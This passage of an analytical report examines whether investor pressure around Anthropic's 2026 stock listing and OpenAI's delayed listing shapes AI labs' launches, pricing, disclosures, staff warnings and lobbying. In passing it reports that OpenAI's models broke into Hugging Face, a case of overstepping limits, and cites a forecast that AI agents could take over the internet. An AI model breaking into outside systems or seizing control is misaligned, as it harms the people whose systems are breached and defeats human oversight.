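
Chance that at least one of four rounds does = 1 − 0.77⁴ ≈ 65%

The more often a lab releases models, the weaker the evidence that a launch close to another event was timed around it. OpenAI launched models about three weeks apart in September 2026, and at that pace no date is more than 11 days from a launch.

The timing of Anthropic's launches and financings in 2025 looks slightly less like coincidence. It launched six major models that year, about one every 61 days, and announced four financings, three of them within a week of a launch. Random dates would match that closely only about 5% of the time, though this figure overstates the evidence for a link because a one-week window can be chosen after seeing the dates. A company might well schedule the two announcements together on purpose, to get more publicity or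 because new investors had already seen the model, but that wouldn't mean it had cut its tests short. Anthropic published a system card on the day of each of those three launches.

The delays between model launches and their system cards don't fit the theory well either. The longest delay followed the launch of GPT-4o, which wasn't close to a funding round, and six of the eight launches closest to a funding round had no delay.

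Release dates can be misleading. GPT-5.2 came out on the day Disney announced its investment, but its launch was part of a "code red" that Altman had declared in response to Google's Gemini 3 (Field, Peters and Hart, 2025). Competition is the reported motive in most of these cases, which fits what Trout calls an "existential" race for market share. The public record of these launches doesn't show any investor asking for a particular release date.

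### How share prices moved

If shareholders punish delays, a listed company's share price should fall when it announces one. Economists test this by subtracting the market's move that day from the share's move, because a 3% drop when the whole market falls 3% is not evidence of a reaction to the company's news. The table shows this calculation for four days of news at Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, using closing prices and the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

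| Date | News | Share price | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 8, 2023 | Google's Bard chatbot makes a mistake in an advert | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.6 points |
| February 26, 2024 | Criticism grows after Google suspends Gemini's images of people | −4.5% | −0.4% | −4.1 points |
| May 15, 2025 | Wall Street Journal reports that Meta is delaying its Behemoth model | −2.4% | +0.4% | −2.8 points |
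| November 19, 2025 | First full day after Google launches Gemini 3 | +3.0% | +0.4% | +2.6 points |

Investors seem to have disliked embarrassing products and liked a strong one. The Meta case is the only delay, and it's poor evidence of investors' attitudes to safety. The newspaper reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model, so shareholders may have been reacting to a weak model rather than a late one. These companies' shares also move two or three points without any AI news, and four days chosen because they were memorable can't establish a pattern.

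Anthropic is a clearer case because nearly all of its value depends on its models, but its share price has been too volatile to interpret. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and were around $86 on the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). On November 24 they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, down 6.5% on the day and below the $83 offering price (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). Fortune reported that by December 4 they were about 45% above the offering price, or roughly $120.

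The cause of the November 24 fall was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, reported that other AI shares were also falling amid worries about valuations and infrastructure spending. That could explain part of Anthropic's drop, but not all of it, since Faisal notes that Anthropic had also missed a rally in AI shares the day before. One analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were still working out what the company was worth.

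Anthropic's shares rose 7% on November 30, after Amodei disclosed the training delay, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The shares had moved almost as far six days earlier on no obvious news. Economists normally use months of earlier prices to estimate how a share moves with the market, so that they can separate a reaction to news from ordinary fluctuations. Anthropic had traded on only 11 days by December 4.

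OpenAI has no daily share price. Shares in Microsoft, its main backer, are a poor substitute because they reflect many other businesses. Technology shares generally were also falling when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as the newsletter Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) mentioned. Even a longer series of prices would miss the delays that never happened. If managers released a model too early because they feared a fall in the share price, outsiders would see an ordinary launch, probably followed by a rise in the shares.

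## Prices, usage limits and advertising

A lab can also try to earn more by raising prices or giving customers less for the same money. Technology companies have often sold a service cheaply to win customers, then charged more once investors wanted profit. If AI labs are following this pattern, prices should have risen or usage limits tightened as listings approached. In 2026 subscribers faced some tighter limits, but most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices for businesses fell.

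### What a $20 subscriber costs

Most software companies spend almost nothing to serve an extra user. A chatbot uses computing power for every answer, so the company's costs rise with use, but a flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber asks.

Suppose a lab charges $20 a month and spends $1 on computing for every million tokens its model reads and $5 for every million it writes. These hypothetical costs are half of what Anthropic charges for its Sonnet 5.5 model, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the data company Sacra. To answer an ordinary question, the model might read 2,000 tokens and write 500. A coding agent, which works through many files and steps, might read 2 million tokens and write 50,000 for one task.

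Light user = 300 questions × $0.0045 = $1.35 a month

Heavy user = 40 coding tasks × $2.25 = $90 a month

The lab makes $18.65 on the light user and loses $70 on the heavy one, before paying for staff or for training the next model. The plan covers its computing costs only if heavy users make up no more than about 21% of subscribers. If wider use of agents raises that share, the plan loses money even if the cost per token stays the same.

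Some subscribers' usage would cost far more at metered rates than their subscriptions do. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* puts one analyst's cost at $25 to $50 a day at metered rates, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, for work that a Claude Max plan had covered for at most $200 a month. *The Raise That Is a Cut*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), cites a customer who paid $800 a month for several accounts and estimated that the same use would cost $12,000 at token prices. If that estimate was right, Anthropic lost money on the customer unless its computing cost less than about 7% of the list price.

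### Tighter limits at the same price

Anthropic launched its Claude Pro plan at $20 a month in September 2023. The plan still costs $20, but the amount of use it includes has changed. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025. On April 4, 2026, it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with outside agent programs such as OpenClaw. The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription to soften the change, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*.

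In May Anthropic became more generous. It raised the weekly limits for its coding agent by 50%, in a promotion that Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) described as temporary, but then extended it several times. In July it also began charging separately for its Fable 5 model, and reversed this within two weeks, according to paddo. On August 29 it announced that it would permanently raise the standard limits by 25% from September 14. Subscribers already had 50% more than the standard, so this was a cut:

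Change in the limit = 125 ÷ 150 − 1 ≈ −17%

A subscriber who uses the whole allowance now pays 20% more for each unit of use. Anthropic itself gave the 17% figure in the same thread. At the end of October, the company dropped a separate five-hour cap for verified subscribers on its $200 plan but did not change weekly limits or prices, as EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported.

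Anthropic may have made the September cut to show investors better margins, since it came six weeks before the company published its S-1, but a shortage of computing explains it at least as well. Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts, according to the amended S-1 quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work* from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI, which had put off its listing, was also short of computing in September. A lab that has to ration computing has good reason to start with heavy subscribers, because they pay the least per token.

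### Why the bill can rise while AI gets cheaper

Businesses mostly pay by the token. The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices per million tokens in the months before Anthropic's listing. The prices come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) and two Chinese reports, 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026) and 吕's *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (2026).

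| Released or repriced in 2026 | Model | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
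| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 |

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year. Estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

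The price of the newest and best model can rise at the same time. OpenAI's best public model cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in June, but Astra cost $10 and $50 in September. The premium for having the best model may not last long. Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic offered Opus 5.5 for 60% less per token and said it matched Fable on most tasks.

A customer's bill also depends on how much AI it uses. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Prices were falling, so these customers must have been using far more AI. Anthropic can therefore earn more from each customer without raising prices.

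Competition is the simpler explanation for the price cuts, though investors might have encouraged them, since they often want growth as well as profit. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reported that the two labs released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22, although only one was about to list. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that Altman had signalled a 75% price cut in July to counter Claude and low-cost Chinese models. Woolf pointed out that without its 80% cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. However, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) linked the price war to both companies' need to convince Wall Street that their businesses could last, and 凤凰网 saw Opus 5.5 as part of Anthropic's effort to win customers before listing.

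Price cuts explain little of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had used just as much at the higher prices, adding that back would raise quarterly growth from 47% to 52%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

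### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in February 2023, added Pro at $200 in December 2024, and brought Go to the US at $8 in January 2026. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and the service had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra. At the invented costs above, answering 100 questions a month from each of a billion people would cost $450 million a month.

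On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to adults in the US on the free and Go plans. Altman had called advertising "a last resort" in 2024. OpenAI (2026) made several promises about the test:

- Advertising does not affect ChatGPT's answers, and each ad carries a label and appears separately from the answer.
- Advertisers can't see conversations or personal details, only totals such as views and clicks.
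- No ads appear for users it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health and politics.
- Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans stay free of ads.

Free users can also turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. By May OpenAI had announced expansions to eight more countries. It said that ads had not affected consumer trust, based on measures it chose and collected itself.

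Outsiders could test the first promise by comparing answers from accounts with and without ads. It would be harder to detect whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to keep people talking, which none of the promises would prevent. Longer and more personal conversations are worth more to OpenAI because it picks ads using the topic of the conversation and, unless the user objects, past chats.

OpenAI was private when it made this change, and it needed money to serve free users whether or not it planned to list. The same month, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of advertising. This promise was easier for Anthropic to make because usage-based charges brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%.

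### Prices and open models at Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30% for new subscribers on February 12, five weeks after its stock market listing, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. The company said it was responding to a rapid increase in users. It had exempted existing subscribers from the increase, but began moving them to the new prices on April 30, with two free months and a temporary discount, according to TechRounder's help page *is the glm coding plan lite still available for 9 per quarter*.

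Zhipu also raised its token prices. GLM-5, its February model, cost $1 per million tokens read and $3.20 per million written, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. GLM-4.7, from December, had cost $0.60 and $2.20. The new model was much larger, which explains some of the difference, and it was still far cheaper than Claude. In April Zhipu charged another 8% to 17% more for GLM-5.1. AlgeriaTech's *The Price War Is Over. The Revenue War Has Begun* treated this increase as a sign that China's 2025 price war was ending.

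Zhipu's higher prices fit better than anything at the American labs with the idea that listed companies seek profit. But Zhipu had reason to charge more even without a listing. In the first half of 2025, before it listed, it lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million and spent 1.15 billion on computing services, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). MiniMax listed one day after Zhipu and did not raise its main price. It charged $1.20 per million output tokens for its M2 model in October 2025 and the same for M2.5 and M2.7 in early 2026. Zhipu's higher prices may also not have lasted, since by summer it was advertising discounts of up to 30%, according to 0dev's *Zhipu AI Relaunches GLM Coding Plan with Points-Based Billing*.

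Zhipu and MiniMax had built their reputations partly by publishing model weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run a published model without paying its developer, and other companies can sell access to it, often for less. In the first months after listing, both companies kept publishing weights but withheld or delayed some. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5 in February but withheld those of GLM-5-Turbo, a version for agents, in March. MiniMax sold access to M2.7 for several weeks before publishing its weights, under a licence that required permission for commercial use.

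Those are small steps towards closed models, and a company doesn't have to be newly listed to take them. Meta had published its Llama models for years but kept Muse Spark closed in April, fourteen years after it went public. Moonshot, a private Chinese rival, was still publishing weights in 2026, while Anthropic has never published the weights for Claude.

### What the accounts revealed

Before October, outsiders had to judge Anthropic's business from leaks and annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed profit margins, cash flow and dependence on large customers among the things only a public S-1 would show. Most of this information became public with the listing.

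| Subject | Before the public S-1 | After the November amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Annualised rate of $65 billion in July | $33.2 billion actually earned in nine months |
| Cash from operations | Not public | $6.6 billion received in nine months |
| Large customers | Not public | Five largest bring in about 25% of revenue |
| Cloud marketplaces | Not public | Nearly half of revenue |
| Customers breaking its rules | Not public | 5% to 7% of revenue |
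| Computing commitments | $518 billion, from a leaked draft | $895.4 billion |

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the cloud marketplaces belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. The figure for revenue from rule-breaking customers may matter most for safety. Anthropic earned between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion in nine months from customers it later found to be violating its policies or terms, so stricter enforcement would cost it money that investors can now quantify.

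Leaks had given a fair idea of the losses. *"We must pay Google the difference"* (Dina, 2026) reported from the draft that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The third-quarter operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

It is still unclear how much Anthropic makes on each answer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of revenue. But Kahn also put research computing alone at $9.7 billion, more than the roughly $8.9 billion that Sacra's figures imply for all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in that period. Third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times total computing costs, down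 from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Neither the 15% share nor this ratio shows whether heavy subscribers cost more than they pay.

OpenAI's accounts remain private. 吕 cites unnamed market reports for a forecast that the company will use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030.

The size of Anthropic's computing commitments gives it a reason to seek more revenue from customers, whatever its shareholders want. According to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as partners finding finance, or can be cancelled before it takes effect. But $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September 30, and customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic had enough cash, investments and available credit to cover about two years of payments at that rate. Kahn reports that Anthropic has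 been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they commit to a minimum spend over several years, so a customer's total bill can rise even though each token costs less.

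## What executives and staff say in public

Prices and accounts show what a lab did, but seldom why. Outsiders learn the reasons mostly from people who work there, and nearly all of them have something at stake. A chief executive knows what investors have asked for, but also wants to keep them happy. A researcher may know exactly how a safety test went but nothing about the talks with investors. Many employees own shares, so a warning that could lower the share price deserves more weight than reassurance.

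### A resignation at Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives': former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

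*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's argument that the labs' safety work is too weak for the pressure it is under, because researchers who see the dangers carry on in the belief that a rival will go faster if they stop. He did not call the work fake, and he blamed competition rather than shareholders. He was well placed to know how his colleagues talked about the danger, but he had joined Anthropic only that year, and a pretraining researcher would not normally see what investors ask for. He probably gained no money by leaving about ten weeks before the shares began trading, because staff who resign usually lose any shares they have not yet earned, although his own terms are not public.

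The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Most headlines left out his view that current models pose little risk, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He worried about future systems that can improve themselves.

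Hubinger runs this research, so he would know whether Anthropic has a plan. His 10% is a personal guess about something that has never happened, and other serious researchers put the figure near zero.

Some sceptics suspected a publicity stunt, but Coxon denied it. State of AI argued that no bank selling the shares would have wanted such a headline weeks before meeting investors. That seems right, because admitting that you have no plan is bad publicity. Semafor's spoof prospectus *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked that an AI company could stop its staff from frightening people online, but that they might then leave.

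Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press, though Dario Amodei spoke publicly that weekend. The company may have been cautious for legal reasons. State of AI reported that the public S-1 was expected in late September, and statements made less than 30 days before a public filing lose one of their main legal protections. The filing was later delayed to October 26, so Anthropic had more freedom to reply than its lawyers could have known at the time.

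People who left earlier had sometimes blamed money more directly. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements. In the New York Times, she predicted that the first ads would follow OpenAI's rules, but that the need for revenue would give it strong incentives to override them later. Because Hitzig had worked on pricing, her testimony is more directly relevant to commercial pressure than Coxon's, but she did not say that OpenAI had already broken its rules.

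### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

On September 11, three days after Coxon resigned, Sam Altman told Fortune that it would be a bad time for OpenAI to list, "given everything happening with safety". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation that the company would not list in 2026.

People at OpenAI had been talking about a 2027 listing for almost a year. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, was aiming for 2027, according to Fortune (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. In June 2026 he reportedly told staff to expect a listing within a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026).

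Later that month, the New York Times reported that advisers had told Altman he could wait until 2027 and list at a value of $1 trillion, or list sooner for less. He told them that any reduction was a nonstarter, according to Quartz (2026). The Decoder reported that the advisers also pointed to volatile technology shares and the weak performance of SpaceX's shares since its IPO. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* also cited OpenAI's growing losses. In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

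*Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) counts three explanations for the same date: valuation, readiness and safety. Stan notes that the safety explanation could still be true. Since the June reports, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the company had paused some of its training. Price had also become a weaker reason to wait. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered in September to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, already more than Altman had reportedly held out for in June. But OpenAI now thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, so its executives may still have been waiting for a better price.

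One person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the private money could let OpenAI delay the listing by another quarter or two. Garfinkle accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present problems.

Altman also said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). If so, it isn't obvious why safety should delay a listing. He may have expected public shareholders to be harder to refuse than private ones, or thought that preparing to list would take up time his managers needed for safety work. He may also have expected frightened investors to pay less for shares, in which case his safety reason for delaying was also about price.

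Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure to list, but some of its backers wanted it to. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13% after the June reports of a delay, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI has since had more ordinary reasons to wait. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion. Revenue flattened after Altman's September remark, so it can't explain what he said.

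In early December, OpenAI reportedly asked employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of winning more users (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026)). Stein's theory predicts similar behavior from managers who care about the current share price. But the report is second-hand, and a company losing this much money and struggling to raise more would want revenue even if it never planned to list.

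### What Anthropic's leaders said before and after filing

If preparing to go public makes executives play down danger, Amodei's warnings should have become milder after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 on June 1. The table lists some of his best-known statements. The earlier ones come from podcasts, an interview with Axios and his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Two of the later ones come from *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) and *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026).

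| Date | Stage | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Private | The chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation is 10% to 25% |
| May 2025 | Private | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years |
| January 2026 | Private | AI companies are themselves one of the dangers |
| February 2026 | Private | Anthropic is under intense commercial pressure |
| August 2026 | SEC reviewing the draft | The fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not delivered |
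| September 2026 | SEC reviewing the draft | AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months |
| October 2026 | Days before the public S-1 | Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms controlled from China |
| November 30, 2026 | Listed | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

The warnings did not soften while the SEC was reviewing the draft. The September forecast is more alarming and more specific than most of what Amodei said when Anthropic had no plans to list. He also kept giving interviews. Bloomberg published a long one with him and his sister and fellow co-founder, Daniela Amodei, nine days after the company submitted its draft (Chang, 2026, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*).

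The last two statements, from October, describe decisions Anthropic had already made, while several of the earlier ones predict what AI will do. Legal advice could explain this change, because the rules that apply close to an offering restrict forecasts more than facts. Amodei may also have preferred to talk about Anthropic's good record while investors were deciding whether to buy its shares. Two statements are too few to establish a pattern. The legal restrictions end around December 13, so if he still avoids forecasts in the spring, they will no longer be a good explanation.

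In February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was extremely hard to survive economically while keeping the company's values. This is his most useful remark for judging the influence of money, because he knew Anthropic's finances better than almost anyone and the admission did not flatter the company. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) said the listing would test the company's commitment to safety. They may be right, but Amodei was describing the need to keep revenue growing while Anthropic was still private, so the test began before the company had public shareholders.

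### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Private lobbying can reveal more than an interview because the company doesn't expect the public to hear it. On October 16, 2026, ten days before Anthropic's public S-1, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

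Anthropic had asked for similar limits on regulation before, so its upcoming listing may not explain its position. In July 2024 it wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, asking them to let the state act before harm occurred only in a few situations, such as an imminent catastrophic risk. In a New York Times essay in June 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws but wrote that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. Anthropic has also supported some regulation that would cost it money, including California's SB 53, which it endorsed in September 2025.

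The leaked bill therefore looks more like Anthropic's old position than a change caused by the listing. It may also have been made weak so that it could pass. But the company's models are much more capable than they were in 2024, so asking for the same limits now means asking for less protection relative to the danger.

Anthropic's public conditions for slowing down also depend on what others do. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer slower progress but that America's adversaries were building the same technology. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the matter would be between him and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could work it out. The February version of Anthropic's safety framework also ties most delays to competitors' actions. In September, Altman similarly hinted at a pact among the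 labs to slow down until safety research caught up. He also said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

A company's promise to slow down if everyone else does may be sincere, but it requires nothing of the company until everyone else agrees. Meanwhile, Randall (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much for a company they expected to stop.

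### What researchers expect financial pressure to do

Most critics worry that investors will push labs to release models too early. A lab could also keep its best models to itself, where outsiders can't examine them, and investors might make that less likely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about this in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

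Interviewers asked whether organisations would release AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research or keep them internal, and what they would use them for. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The table shows how many interviews included each reason.

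| Reasons to release | Interviews | Reasons to keep internal | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial pressure | 10 | Keeping an advantage over rivals | 12 |
| Government intervention | 7 | Limited computing power | 10 |
| Business model and culture | 6 | Security | 6 |
| Customers' specialist uses | 4 | | |
| Secrets leak anyway | 3 | | |

Financial pressure was the most common reason for expecting labs to release their best models. A start-up founder argued that labs have to show revenue growth because they need to "raise another $20 billion every year". On this view, a lab that depends on investors has to keep selling its best work, which at least lets outsiders see what it can do. A lab inside a large technology company is freer to keep a model secret.

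These numbers show which arguments researchers find plausible, not what labs do. Only four people clearly expected public release, so at least six of the ten who mentioned financial pressure did not clearly expect it to lead to release. The sample was not random, and people who agree to discuss self-improving AI may worry about it more than those who decline. A single researcher sorted the reasons into categories, and no second reader checked the sorting. Anthropic's model Claude helped classify people's overall positions. Most participants would also have known little about their employers' dealings with investors.

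Labs have since done some of both, as Anthropic did by selling Mythos only to selected companies.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Coxon and Hubinger could speak openly partly because of a dispute two years earlier. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

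Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take the shares back. OpenAI said it had never used this power. Within a week of the first report, it promised not to cancel anyone's earned shares and released most former staff from the ban on criticism. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included similar terms and said it would no longer enforce them.

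OpenAI used agreements tied to employees' shares to keep them quiet, so silence from former staff before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they had no concerns. It did this even though it was still controlled by a nonprofit and had no plans to list.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that unusual corporate structures would not be enough to change this. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and to accept public disclosure if those routes failed. Whistleblower laws offered them little help because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts,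 and few of the risks they feared involved breaking a law.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of the most capable models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might include Hubinger but not a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It applies to reports to managers and government officials, not posts on X, so it probably would not have protected either man's statements in September.

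A stock market listing gives employees another protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. Anthropic's staff gained this protection in November. People who report violations of securities law to the SEC are also protected at private companies, and the SEC can fine a private company for discouraging such reports. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff give up their right to a whistleblower's reward.

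These laws protect someone who reports that a lab misled its investors about a dangerous model, but they do little for someone who reports a danger the company has already disclosed to investors. Anthropic's employees may find it harder to argue that the company hid a danger because its prospectus warned about so many.

A listing also weakens a company's power over former employees. The documents that Vox published let OpenAI exclude former staff from the private sales where they could sell their shares. Former employees of a listed company can sell to anyone once the usual waiting period after an IPO ends. Until they sell, they still have a financial reason not to share bad news about the company.

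## Studies of companies that went public in other industries

Employees can describe the pressure at their own lab, but they can't observe how the lab would have behaved with different shareholders. Economists have come closer to an answer in other industries, where thousands of companies have gone public and left decades of records on their patents, staff, pollution and accidents. The best studies suggest that a listing changes a company, but their findings differ on whether it makes the company safer.

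### How a falling stock market creates a comparison

Comparing a company before and after its listing is a poor way to measure the listing's effects. Technology companies produce less influential patents after going public, but the decline starts about two years before the listing. Many companies probably list just after their best work, when investors will pay the most, and would have declined anyway. Profits also tend to fall after a listing, but they fall similarly at companies that file to list and then withdraw.

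In an ideal experiment, a lottery would decide which companies list. Nobody can run one, so economists look for natural experiments, in which chance events partly decide who lists. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, used changes in the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies. A company that has filed to list needs time to find buyers for its shares. If the Nasdaq falls in those weeks, the company is much more likely to cancel its listing, however good its research is.

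Comparing the companies that listed with those that withdrew would not be enough, because some withdraw after investors look closely and lose interest. Bernstein's method gets around this in four steps:

1. Collect all the companies that filed, whether or not they went on to list.
2. Record how the Nasdaq moved in the two months after each filing.
3. Compare companies that filed before a rise with similar ones that filed before a fall, ignoring for the moment which of them listed.
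4. Attribute any later difference between the two groups to the extra listings in the luckier group.

Suppose that 90% of the lucky companies list and 70% of the unlucky ones do. Five years later, other inventors have cited the lucky group's patents 6.4 times on average and the unlucky group's 7.2 times. (These figures are invented.)

Effect of listing = (6.4 − 7.2) ÷ (0.90 − 0.70) = −4 citations per patent

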